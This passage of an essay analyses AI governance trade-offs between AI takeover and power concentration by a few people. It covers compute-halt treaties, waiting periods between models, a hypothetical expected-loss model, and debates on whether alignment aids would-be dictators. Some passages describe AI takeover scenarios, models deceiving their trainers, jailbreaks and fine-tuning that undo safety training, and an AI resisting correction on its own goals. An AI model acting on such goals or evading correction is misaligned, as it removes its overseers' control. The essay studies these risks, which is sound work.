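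Scher and colleagues think alignment may well be that difficult. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years. They propose a halt that could last for decades, but acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for it and suggest introducing the halt in stages.

The draft agreement would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. People could keep using the many existing models above that limit, but the draft would ban further training on them above 10²³ operations. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and anyone could carry out smaller ones freely.

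Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into sites that it had declared to an international technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Sixteen of these chips could reach the 10²² threshold in about a week, but would need two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Private owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any, and the technical body would have to agree to the move.

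A company planning a medium-sized run would have to submit its code and let the technical body's staff examine its training data under supervision. Inspectors from the United States and China would visit the data centre, and the run could begin only if both approved it in writing. The run could use only methods on an approved list. At the declared sites, the technical body could also use cameras, power measurements and devices that let the agreement's governing council switch off chips if it could not confirm that their owners were obeying the rules.

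The agreement would restrict research too, because better algorithms would make the limits on training useless. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a legal training run in five years could match one that takes about 240 times as much computing power today. Countries would therefore ban some research, as well as funding, publishing or teaching it. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

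Governments would enforce the agreement with sanctions at first and could then use stronger means to disrupt a forbidden project, including one in a country that had never signed. At the start, only the United States and China would sit on the governing council. The council would decide by consensus, and either country could veto anything the technical body did. The head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the council approved it.

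This arrangement avoids one danger of the enforcers described earlier, which is that they would need stronger AI than everyone else. Under the MIRI plan, neither superpower could legally train a more powerful model, and neither could use the council against the other. But together they would have great power over every other country. Their vetoes would also not protect people inside the United States or China from their own governments, which would have records of AI researchers and the power to punish them for their work.

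The exceptions could be dangerous as well. The technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes it considered safe, and foreign inspectors could have less access to military and intelligence sites. The second exception is there because governments might otherwise refuse to take part, but a leader who wanted to train a secretly loyal AI would probably do it at one of those sites. The halt would also leave the strongest existing models with the companies and governments that already had them, so it would keep the gap between them and everyone else from growing but wouldn't close it.

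Scher and colleagues admit that someone could misuse the agreement for authoritarian ends. To guard against this, they suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. They argue that the present course is much more dangerous because, if a private company develops an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They don't estimate the probability of either that outcome or abuse of their own system.

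### Whether a ban would also prevent extreme power concentration

In the online discussion of the 80,000 Hours profile of power concentration, one reader complained that the profile had left out his favourite way to prevent a small group from taking over, which was to ban superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. Nobody can use superintelligence to rule everyone else if nobody has it. Carlsmith similarly thinks governments that do not fear misalignment might still support a pause, because it would stop a rival from using AI to achieve military supremacy.

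The profile's author replied that AI might dangerously concentrate power well before it reached superintelligence, and that to prevent this, governments might have to ban AGI and perhaps stop AI development quite soon. The reader doubted that this made much difference, since AGI could quickly build superintelligence and any effective ban would have to stop both. The MIRI plan is also meant to halt development before AI can automate its own research.

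The timing of a pause matters because a ban on new models leaves existing ones available. If governments halted development after AI had become good enough to replace soldiers and officials, a leader could still use it to stage a coup. An earlier halt would leave would-be dictators with weaker tools, but governments would have to act on less evidence of danger.

A ban that most people obey could also make cheating more rewarding. Today, a company that secretly built a much stronger model would probably face competitors a few months behind it, some of which might expose or resist it. If those competitors had all stopped five years earlier, a secret project that succeeded would have no rival with comparable technology. Such a ban could therefore concentrate power more than competition would, even if it made any single attempt less likely to succeed. How serious this problem is depends on how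 quickly inspectors could find a hidden project and whether anyone could then stop it.

Pauses can also shift power between countries. Carlsmith worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states, either by restraining only their own companies or by giving others time to catch up. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead under their agreement. Someone who fears American dominance might see this as an advantage, but anyone who thinks a democracy is less likely to abuse the technology would see it as a serious drawback.

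The reader described the ban as a stopgap, so someone would eventually have to decide how to end it. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment research has had years of proven success, and perhaps until a globally monitored development project exists. If that project were the only one allowed to build superintelligence, its members would have trouble controlling the project, which is the problem Forethought's plan for an international project tries to solve. The time gained by a ban would help only if the members used it to agree on checks that would still work once the project became extremely powerful.

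### Calls to slow down in 2026

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The most prominent calls of 2026 were more modest. In a September essay, Amodei urged the industry to pace itself, with outside evaluators in the laboratories, coordination among developers and cooperation between countries. In November he suggested a 60-to-90-day wait between models, which would slow developers down without stopping them.

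A national regulator could enforce a rule like this by checking a company's records to see when a new model first worked on its successor, and evaluators inside the company could confirm the date. The rule would not require a worldwide enforcer or a search for hidden chips abroad. Enforcement would be more like ordinary financial regulation than global surveillance, though it would still depend on trustworthy records, and a chief executive might try to exempt a private project.

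A purely national rule lets foreign developers catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Two 90-day waits or three 60-day waits would use up that time if American developers made no other progress while they waited, but they would probably make some, so the lead might last longer. Even if China joined the pause, Scher and colleagues expected another country to catch up within a couple of years unless the agreement also restrained developers elsewhere.

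Coordination between companies also raises competition concerns. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google privately agreed to delay their next models, customers would wait longer for them, and none of the three would have to worry about another getting ahead. Antitrust law exists partly to stop agreements like this between competitors, and a good motive may not excuse them. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the court rejected public safety as a justification for restricting competition.

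This is why the request for an antitrust exemption, which the Townhall piece called dubious, matters. An exemption could be limited to sharing evidence of dangerous behaviour and agreeing on safety tests. If it also let companies agree on release dates, the leading ones could use it to protect their profits, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether a delay was for safety. Companies can legally ask for a law that applies to everyone, which would not depend on a private agreement.

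Such a law could still favour the leaders. If it banned training any model stronger than the best one now available, smaller companies could catch up with the leaders but never overtake them, and the leaders would already have the customers and data centres. If it banned matching the leaders' current models, it would make their advantage permanent. A waiting period for each new model would be fairer to smaller companies, because they could keep working while the leaders waited. Whether Amodei's plan would burden smaller competitors, as Sacks complains, therefore depends largely on its details, including how much it would cost them to prove compliance.

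## Whether the two risks can be ranked separately

A government choosing between a licensing law for AI developers and a single national project could simplify the decision by ranking the two risks separately. It would decide how much each risk matters, assign each to its own specialists, and let them recommend measures without considering how those measures affect the other.

Someone can coherently believe that an AI takeover is more likely than lasting rule by a small group, or that it would be worse. But agreeing on which risk is larger isn't enough to choose a measure, because the measure that most reduces the larger risk may increase the smaller one so much that a weaker measure, or none at all, would leave people better off.

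### An example with invented numbers

Let *m* be the chance of an AI takeover, and let *c* be the chance of lasting rule by a few people if no takeover happens. Let *k* be how bad that rule would be compared with a takeover, so *k* = 0.5 means half as bad. If a takeover counts as a loss of 1 and a future without either disaster counts as 0, the expected loss is

*m* + (1 − *m*)*ck*.

The factor (1 − *m*) appears because a small group cannot go on ruling if AI systems have taken over.

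Suppose a government can do nothing, license developers, or merge them into a single project. All the numbers here are hypothetical:

| Option | *m* | *c* | Loss if *k* = 0.1 | Loss if *k* = 0.5 | Loss if *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.208 | 0.240 | 0.280 |
| Licensing | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.178 | 0.212 | 0.253 |
| Single project | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.171 | 0.256 | 0.363 |

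The single project does the most to prevent a takeover, but it makes rule by a few much more likely. It is the best option if *k* is 0.1 and the worst if *k* is 0.5. It beats licensing only if *k* is below about 0.15, and beats doing nothing only if *k* is below about 0.38.

Specialists who looked only at *m* would choose the single project whatever the value of *k*. Their mistake would be to ignore the project's side effect, and they could still be right about which risk is larger. If the government does nothing and *k* is 0.5, takeover contributes 0.20 to the expected loss and rule by a few contributes 0.04.

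People who cared only about preventing rule by a few would make a different mistake. The overall chance of that outcome is (1 − *m*)*c*, which is 8% if the government does nothing and 8.3% under licensing. The chance is higher under licensing because humans are more likely to stay in charge. These people would therefore reject licensing, although it gives a smaller loss than doing nothing for any *k* below 10.

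A government does not need to know *k* exactly to choose between licensing and the single project. Suppose an official thinks there is a 70% chance that *k* is 0.1 and a 30% chance that it is 1. The average is 0.37, and at that value the loss is about 0.20 under licensing and about 0.23 under the single project. So an official who thinks rule by a few would probably be fairly mild can still have good reason to reject the single project.

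The result also depends on how well each measure works. If the single project cut the chance of a takeover to 0.10 instead of 0.15, it would beat licensing for any *k* below about 0.49. If that chance stayed at 0.15 but the project raised *c* only to 0.15, it would beat licensing for any *k* below about 0.45. These numbers are made up and can't settle whether real companies should merge. Hadshar and Davidson's tentative verdict against a merger rests on their judgement of the same quantities. Anyone who recommends a merger because it would reduce misalignment is also assuming something about *c* and *k*, perhaps without realising it.

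### How preventing a takeover affects the other risk

What people do with AI matters more as a takeover becomes less likely. In the model, cutting *c* by one percentage point reduces the expected loss by (1 − *m*)*k* points, which is 0.5*k* if the chance of a takeover is 50% and 0.9*k* if it is 10%. Progress on misalignment that lowered the chance from 50% to 10% would therefore make work against power concentration nearly twice as valuable, even if that progress had no effect on *c*.

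But better alignment techniques could easily raise *c*, because a usurper needs AI that obeys. Suppose they halve *m* from 0.20 to 0.10 and double *c* from 0.10 to 0.20. If *k* is 0.5, the expected loss falls from 0.24 to 0.19. It would have fallen to 0.145 if *c* had stayed the same, so the rise in *c* cancels about half of the benefit. In this example, the techniques would do harm overall only if rule by a few were worse than a takeover.

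Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examined whether several alignment techniques might have this kind of side effect. In one family of techniques, developers train a model on ratings that people or another AI system give its answers, usually to make it helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful and honest model is also more useful to someone planning an attack. Training the model to be harmless counters this, but users keep finding ways around that training, and a small amount of further training can undo it. The researchers who developed constitutional AI, the version that uses ratings from another AI system, acknowledged that the method could make harmful systems easier to train.

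Developers can also change a model's internal activity directly, which researchers call representation engineering. For example, they can find a pattern in the model that corresponds to honesty and strengthen it, or use the same method to weaken it. Chatbot users cannot do this because they have no access to the model's internals, but the company's engineers can, and so can anyone who has stolen the weights or downloaded an open model.

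The people with the most access could therefore misuse these techniques most thoroughly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call misuse by designers the most straightforward scenario. A company might carefully train a model to serve the public, but its chief executive could then use the same techniques to retrain it, as could a government that had threatened the company's engineers. The usual safety tests check what customers can make a model do, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want tests to cover misuse by designers and thieves as well.

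Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think alignment has to increase misuse. They call an AI system statically aligned if it shares its operators' current goals but doesn't adapt when those goals change. A general planning a coup over two years would have trouble using such a system, because he would need it to keep adapting to his plans. A dynamically aligned system keeps up with its operators' wishes, which makes it easier both to correct and to exploit. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are unsure which kind of alignment today's techniques produce.

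A system could also have its own goal of resisting misuse. If it were far more capable than its operators, a would-be dictator might find it very hard to redirect. But safety researchers often want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct or shut them down. Corrigibility would let engineers fix a system that a developer had given the wrong goals by mistake, but it would also let a dictator who captured the laboratory change the system's goals.

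Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think robustness research may avoid much of the conflict. The aim is to keep a system's behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations and when someone is trying to trick it, without giving anyone new ways to choose its goals. This could stop users from using prompts to get around a model's safeguards. Robustness helps much less if the system's goals were bad to begin with, because a very robust system would also be hard to redirect. They also see promise in AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a system in case it is working against its operators.

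Their evidence is a survey of how a few techniques work, and they describe their conclusion as speculative. Nobody has measured how much any of these techniques changes the chance of a dictatorship. They also say that even if every alignment technique increased misuse, some might still be worth using, depending on how much each risk changed.

### The "alignment trap"

In an essay on an online forum, one writer takes the argument further, calling the problem "the alignment trap" and warning that safety research may be giving powerful people the means to control everyone else. Dictators and exploitative companies have always had trouble getting people to stay loyal, pass on accurate information and work together. Obedient AI could give a ruler an organisation that does all of this almost perfectly, before any AI system is capable of taking power for itself.

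The writer gives two reasons why safety research could make matters worse. If several groups have similar AI, those most determined to seize power may use it more aggressively than those who only want to defend themselves. And AI that is easier to control is more useful to businesses, so it attracts investment and speeds up development. The writer suggests that researchers consider keeping their safety discoveries private, as some already do with research that makes AI more capable.

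Many readers agreed there was a conflict but rejected this remedy. They pointed out that if nobody learned to control AI, powerful AI systems might still be built, and would then pursue power for themselves. One reader thought developers would find it easier to build AI that follows its owner's instructions than AI that cares about humanity. He thought this could lead to a permanent dictatorship, but he expected uncontrollable AI to wipe people out. Another doubted that safety research speeds up development much, since at least one company would probably go as fast as it could anyway.

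Secrecy could also concentrate power. If an independent researcher found a way to detect hidden loyalties and told only the leading AI companies, their executives would learn how to hide loyalties better, while outside auditors would still lack the method. But instructions for making a model obey one person regardless of the law would help a plotter more than an auditor. Several readers said more generally that different kinds of safety research have different effects, and one suggested deciding case by case what to publish.

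The essay therefore supports checking what a technique lets people do more than it supports stopping or hiding alignment research as a whole. In the model's terms, the writer worries that *c* will rise as *m* falls. That matters, but it doesn't show that the rise in *c* outweighs the fall in *m*.

### How bad lasting rule by a few would be

The value of *k* depends partly on how long the rule would last. Dictators eventually die, and their regimes have faced strikes, uprisings and foreign rivals. 80,000 Hours thinks AI could remove all these limits. AI systems could keep enforcing a dead leader's wishes, strikes would no longer be effective, and a regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign rivals.

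In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar said that even if several powers survived, they might use AI to enforce a permanent agreement between them. She is generally sceptical of claims that anything will last forever, because unexpected changes may happen. But she thinks rule by a few would be worth preventing even if it lasted only ten years.

An AI takeover might not be permanent either. Hadshar points out that the AI could leave people alive on Earth and later change its goals. Extinction is the only outcome people certainly could not reverse, so *k* should be lower if a takeover would usually kill everyone. In another online debate, one participant put the probability that humanity would survive losing control at perhaps 80% or more. He reasoned that keeping people alive would use a minute fraction of the solar system's resources, so a powerful AI would need only a slight reason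 to do it. Others thought extinction was the most likely result.

Cruelty could make *k* much higher. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population between 1975 and 1979, and 80,000 Hours cites this as an example of what a small group with unchecked power can do. People willing to seize power may be unusually selfish or malicious, and even a well-meaning ruler could mistreat people once they became inconvenient. But many dictators repress people because they fear losing power. A ruler whom nobody could remove would have less reason to jail journalists, though he might still do it out of spite or ideology.

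Even a kind ruler might leave people with a much worse future than they could have had. If a handful of people decided what to build and teach, fewer ways of life might survive, and those people might never question their own moral views. If the Romans had made their values permanent, people might still be keeping slaves. Under a more open system, people can persuade one another that an accepted practice is wrong. Many also consider it unjust for people to be ruled without a say, even comfortably.

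One participant in the discussion of the 80,000 Hours profile made a more optimistic argument. If advanced AI makes goods extremely cheap, even a largely selfish ruler could provide a very good life for everyone. If the world economy became a thousand times larger and one person controlled all of it, that person could match the combined income of everyone alive today by giving away 0.1%. The participant accepted that moral progress might end, but thought that very few people would suffer badly.

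A ruler might not be generous even if the arithmetic shows he could afford to be. Hadshar notes that rich countries already let people in poor countries starve, although preventing it would cost them little. People under such a ruler could also lose everything if he changed his mind, because they would have no way to hold him to his promises. How much this argument lowers *k* depends on how likely the ruler is to be generous, and on how much people value freedom and a say in government as well as comfort.

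A measure can change *k* as well as the chance of each outcome. Suppose that if the checks inside a single project failed to stop officials from taking power, they would still lead several officials to share it and treat people fairly well. If *k* were then 0.2 under the project and 0.5 under licensing, the expected losses in the earlier example would be about 0.193 and 0.212, so the project would be the better choice. Someone who favours a merger could argue this, but would have to explain why the failed checks would still moderate the officials.

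### Whether a human ruler could be worse than a misaligned AI

Most of these arguments treat a takeover by AI as the worse outcome. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking it would be worse for one person or a small group to seize total power than for AI to do so. If he is right, *k* is above 1. He calls the piece a rough research note and says he is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

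Davidson compares ordinary people and AI systems before considering the ones that would seize power. He thinks today's models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Evolution often rewarded humans for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life still does. Developers can watch an AI system during training much more closely than anyone can watch a person, and reward it for behaving well. He admits this will be harder once AI can fool its developers.

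An AI that seizes power would be atypical, since its training would have failed in at least one important way. We also know much less about the range of values AIs might have than about the range among humans, most of whom want things like friendship and happiness. An AI that took over might therefore have much stranger or worse values than a typical human who did.

Davidson thinks this consideration is weaker than it looks. Whether an AI seizes power may depend mostly on whether it accepts correction and respects people's rights, and less on what it ultimately wants. Developers might fail to make an AI accept correction but still teach it to care about human welfare. Such an AI would take over but might then use its power fairly well.

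Davidson expects humans who seize power to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and some might want revenge or enjoy hurting people. An AI with alien goals would have no reason to be sadistic, and its developers would try not to teach it to be. He also expects an AI capable of taking over the world to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, although a human who followed good AI advice could avoid them too.

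His own main reservation is that developers may train future AI systems less on people's judgements about good behaviour and far more on automated tasks, such as writing software that passes a test. This would reward planning and persistence more than kindness. A system trained this way might use most of the world's resources for something people would consider worthless.

Readers of the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed about several of these points. One said the arguments made him think a human takeover would be better on average, though he was uncertain. Another thought Davidson was too confident that AI would care about things humans understand. Some systems trained to identify tumours in medical images have learned to identify rulers instead. A more capable system might learn a goal that nobody could recognise as a mistake.

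The same reader argued that almost no competent person wants human extinction, whereas many goals a misaligned AI might have would lead to it. Someone replied that history offers little evidence about this, because no ruler has ever had absolute power. Past dictators needed other people's cooperation, but a dictator with advanced AI could replace almost everyone with AI companions and servants. The first reader thought most people would still want the company, admiration or even fear of real people. He added that as long as some people survived, they might later build a better society.

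These arguments concern what someone might do with a kind of power that nobody has ever held, so no experiment settles them. Today's chatbots give some evidence of how training affects AI, but they have nothing to gain by acting selfishly in a test. One reader made this point about experiments in which models shared imaginary money generously.

Another reader thought Davidson's argument holds only if alignment is easy. If alignment is hard, a takeover is more likely and the AI that takes over will probably have worse values, so *m* is high and *k* is low. Both favour measures such as a single project. If alignment is easy, *m* is low and *k* is high, which weakens the case for such measures. People can therefore disagree strongly about mergers mainly because they disagree about how hard alignment is, even if they say they are arguing about dictatorship.

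Extra funding for alignment research would mostly matter in cases where developers would otherwise have narrowly failed to align their AI. An AI that was almost aligned might keep some concern for people, so the takeover that the funding prevents could be less terrible than a typical one. That would make *k* higher for a funding decision than for a comparison of average outcomes.

### The case for keeping the risks apart

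Despite these connections, it makes practical sense for different people to work on the two risks. A researcher who studies how models deceive their trainers knows little about military chains of command, and a constitutional lawyer may know little about neural networks. If each had to estimate every effect of their work on the other risk, both would get less done and would be guessing about a subject they don't understand.

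Combining the risks in a formula can make weak judgements look precise. Two advisers might agree on everything that can be tested about a licensing law, then each choose *k* to get the answer they wanted. If a regulator asked only whether the law would make a takeover less likely, experts could do more to answer the question. This is a good reason not to rely on a single number for *k*, but the government can still look for the value at which its decision would change and ask whether it has good reason to think *k* is above or below it.

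Separate ranking would also do little harm if few measures reduced one risk at the expense of the other. Many technical measures, such as audits for hidden goals, can help with both. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this is often true of laws and other social measures too. Their examples include less racing between developers, independent risk assessments, clearer liability for harm, and identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power. They see no clear reason why a measure that works well against one risk would worsen the other, so they suggest emphasizing these social measures over narrow technical ones.

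However, they compare takeover with misuse in general, which includes terrorism as well as dictatorship. An identity check may stop a terrorist from renting enough chips to build a dangerous model and also let officials refuse chips to a political opponent. It would then reduce misuse overall while increasing the risk of concentrated power. Slowing development can also mean anything from a waiting period to a worldwide enforcement agency. Their conclusion is more convincing for laws that apply equally to the government than for ones that give officials new powers over everyone else. They do recognise one conflict among social measures, which is that publishing a powerful model's weights may spread power but makes the model harder to keep aligned.

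Some people who worry about misaligned AI fear that treating power concentration as another catastrophic AI risk will draw attention away from misalignment. One contributor to a debate among longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, asked why so many of them had shifted their focus from preventing extinction to preventing dictatorship. She saw some good reasons for the shift: alignment looks more promising than it did a decade ago, American checks and balances seem weaker, and AI has advanced gradually enough for ambitious people to see what it could do for them.

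But she also saw less good reasons. Most people find a dictatorship easier to imagine than extinction, so campaigners who want a broad coalition have an incentive to emphasise dictatorship. Others may just be following the change in mood around them. She thought it was extremely hard to affect the world thousands of years from now, and that preventing extinction was one of the few ways to do it.

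Others replied that the shift corrected an imbalance. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to prevent AI from concentrating power to an extreme degree, and of one public grant programme, worth $4 million. Hadshar thinks the problem is so neglected that, even if it were a hundredth as important as extinction, working on it could still be a competitive choice for the next person looking for work. In an informal poll at a meeting on existential risk, participants ranked it above misaligned AI as a priority for a talented newcomer, but only 16 people answered, and they may not have been representative of the meeting.

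We can use a problem's neglect to judge where another researcher might do the most good, but not which risk is larger or which law to pass. The argument from neglect also weakens as more people join the field. Neither side in the debate offered evidence that work on misalignment had declined. A decline would be a loss, since a newcomer who studies coups might otherwise have found a way to detect a deceptive model.

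But a misalignment researcher can consider how a proposal would affect power without changing careers. Before recommending a merger, they could, for example, ask a specialist in coups to review it. The review would take days of work, while a merger that went wrong might be impossible to undo.

People could also misuse concern about power concentration to block every safety law. A company that disliked outside testing could call it a power grab by officials, even if the testers had no control over the models. In the worked example, a government that accepted this complaint would do nothing instead of adopting licensing, which would increase the expected loss at every value of *k* in the table. The complaint deserves an answer when the company can identify a new power and someone who could abuse it.

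### When separate ranking is safe

Whether a side effect is large enough to matter depends on *k*. Suppose a measure reduces *m* by *a* and raises *c* by *b*. It is worth adopting if

*a*(1 − *ck*) > (1 − *m*′)*bk*,

where *c* is the chance of rule by a few before the measure and *m*′ is the chance of a takeover after it. With *c* at 0.10 and *m*′ at 0.15, each percentage point taken off the chance of a takeover is worth up to about 12 extra points of *c* if *k* is 0.1. It is worth about two points if *k* is 0.5, and about one if *k* is 1. A measure with a side effect far below these limits can safely go to misalignment specialists alone.

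Specialists can also choose safely among options that leave *c* the same. In the example, they would correctly choose licensing if the only alternative were doing nothing, but they would make mistakes once the single project was also an option. A government could therefore first check whether each proposal would remove independent developers or give one body control over both the models and their oversight. Specialists could then choose among the proposals that did neither.

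If a measure reduces both risks, specialists will agree that it helps, though they may disagree about how much. They could still choose badly if money or political support were limited. Suppose one audit programme reduces *m* by 2 percentage points and does nothing about hidden loyalties, while another that costs the same reduces *m* by 1.5 points and *c* by 4. Someone who considered only takeovers would choose the first. If *m* started at 0.20, *c* at 0.10 and *k* at 0.5, the second would reduce the expected loss by about 1.6 times as much.

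A specialist in power concentration also has to consider everyone who might seize power. For example, auditors might remove every hidden instruction from the AI systems that a company sells to the army, which would stop the company's chief executive from using the systems in a coup. But Hadshar points out that the company might also have secretly built in a way to disable the systems if the government misused them to seize power, and the audit would remove that protection too. If *c* counted only coups by companies, the audit would look better than it was.

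Like a merger, limits on open weights and worldwide chip controls can affect who holds power so much that assessing the effect can't wait for a later review. So can a ban on superintelligence, even though the reader who proposed it as a stopgap hoped it would stop any small group from taking over.

Measures that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together. A registry of AI chips might give officials little extra power while several companies compete and courts can review its use. If the government later merged the companies into one project, the registry would help the project's leaders find anyone trying to build a rival. One team could approve the registry and another the merger, each for good reasons, and neither would notice the danger unless someone assessed both measures together.
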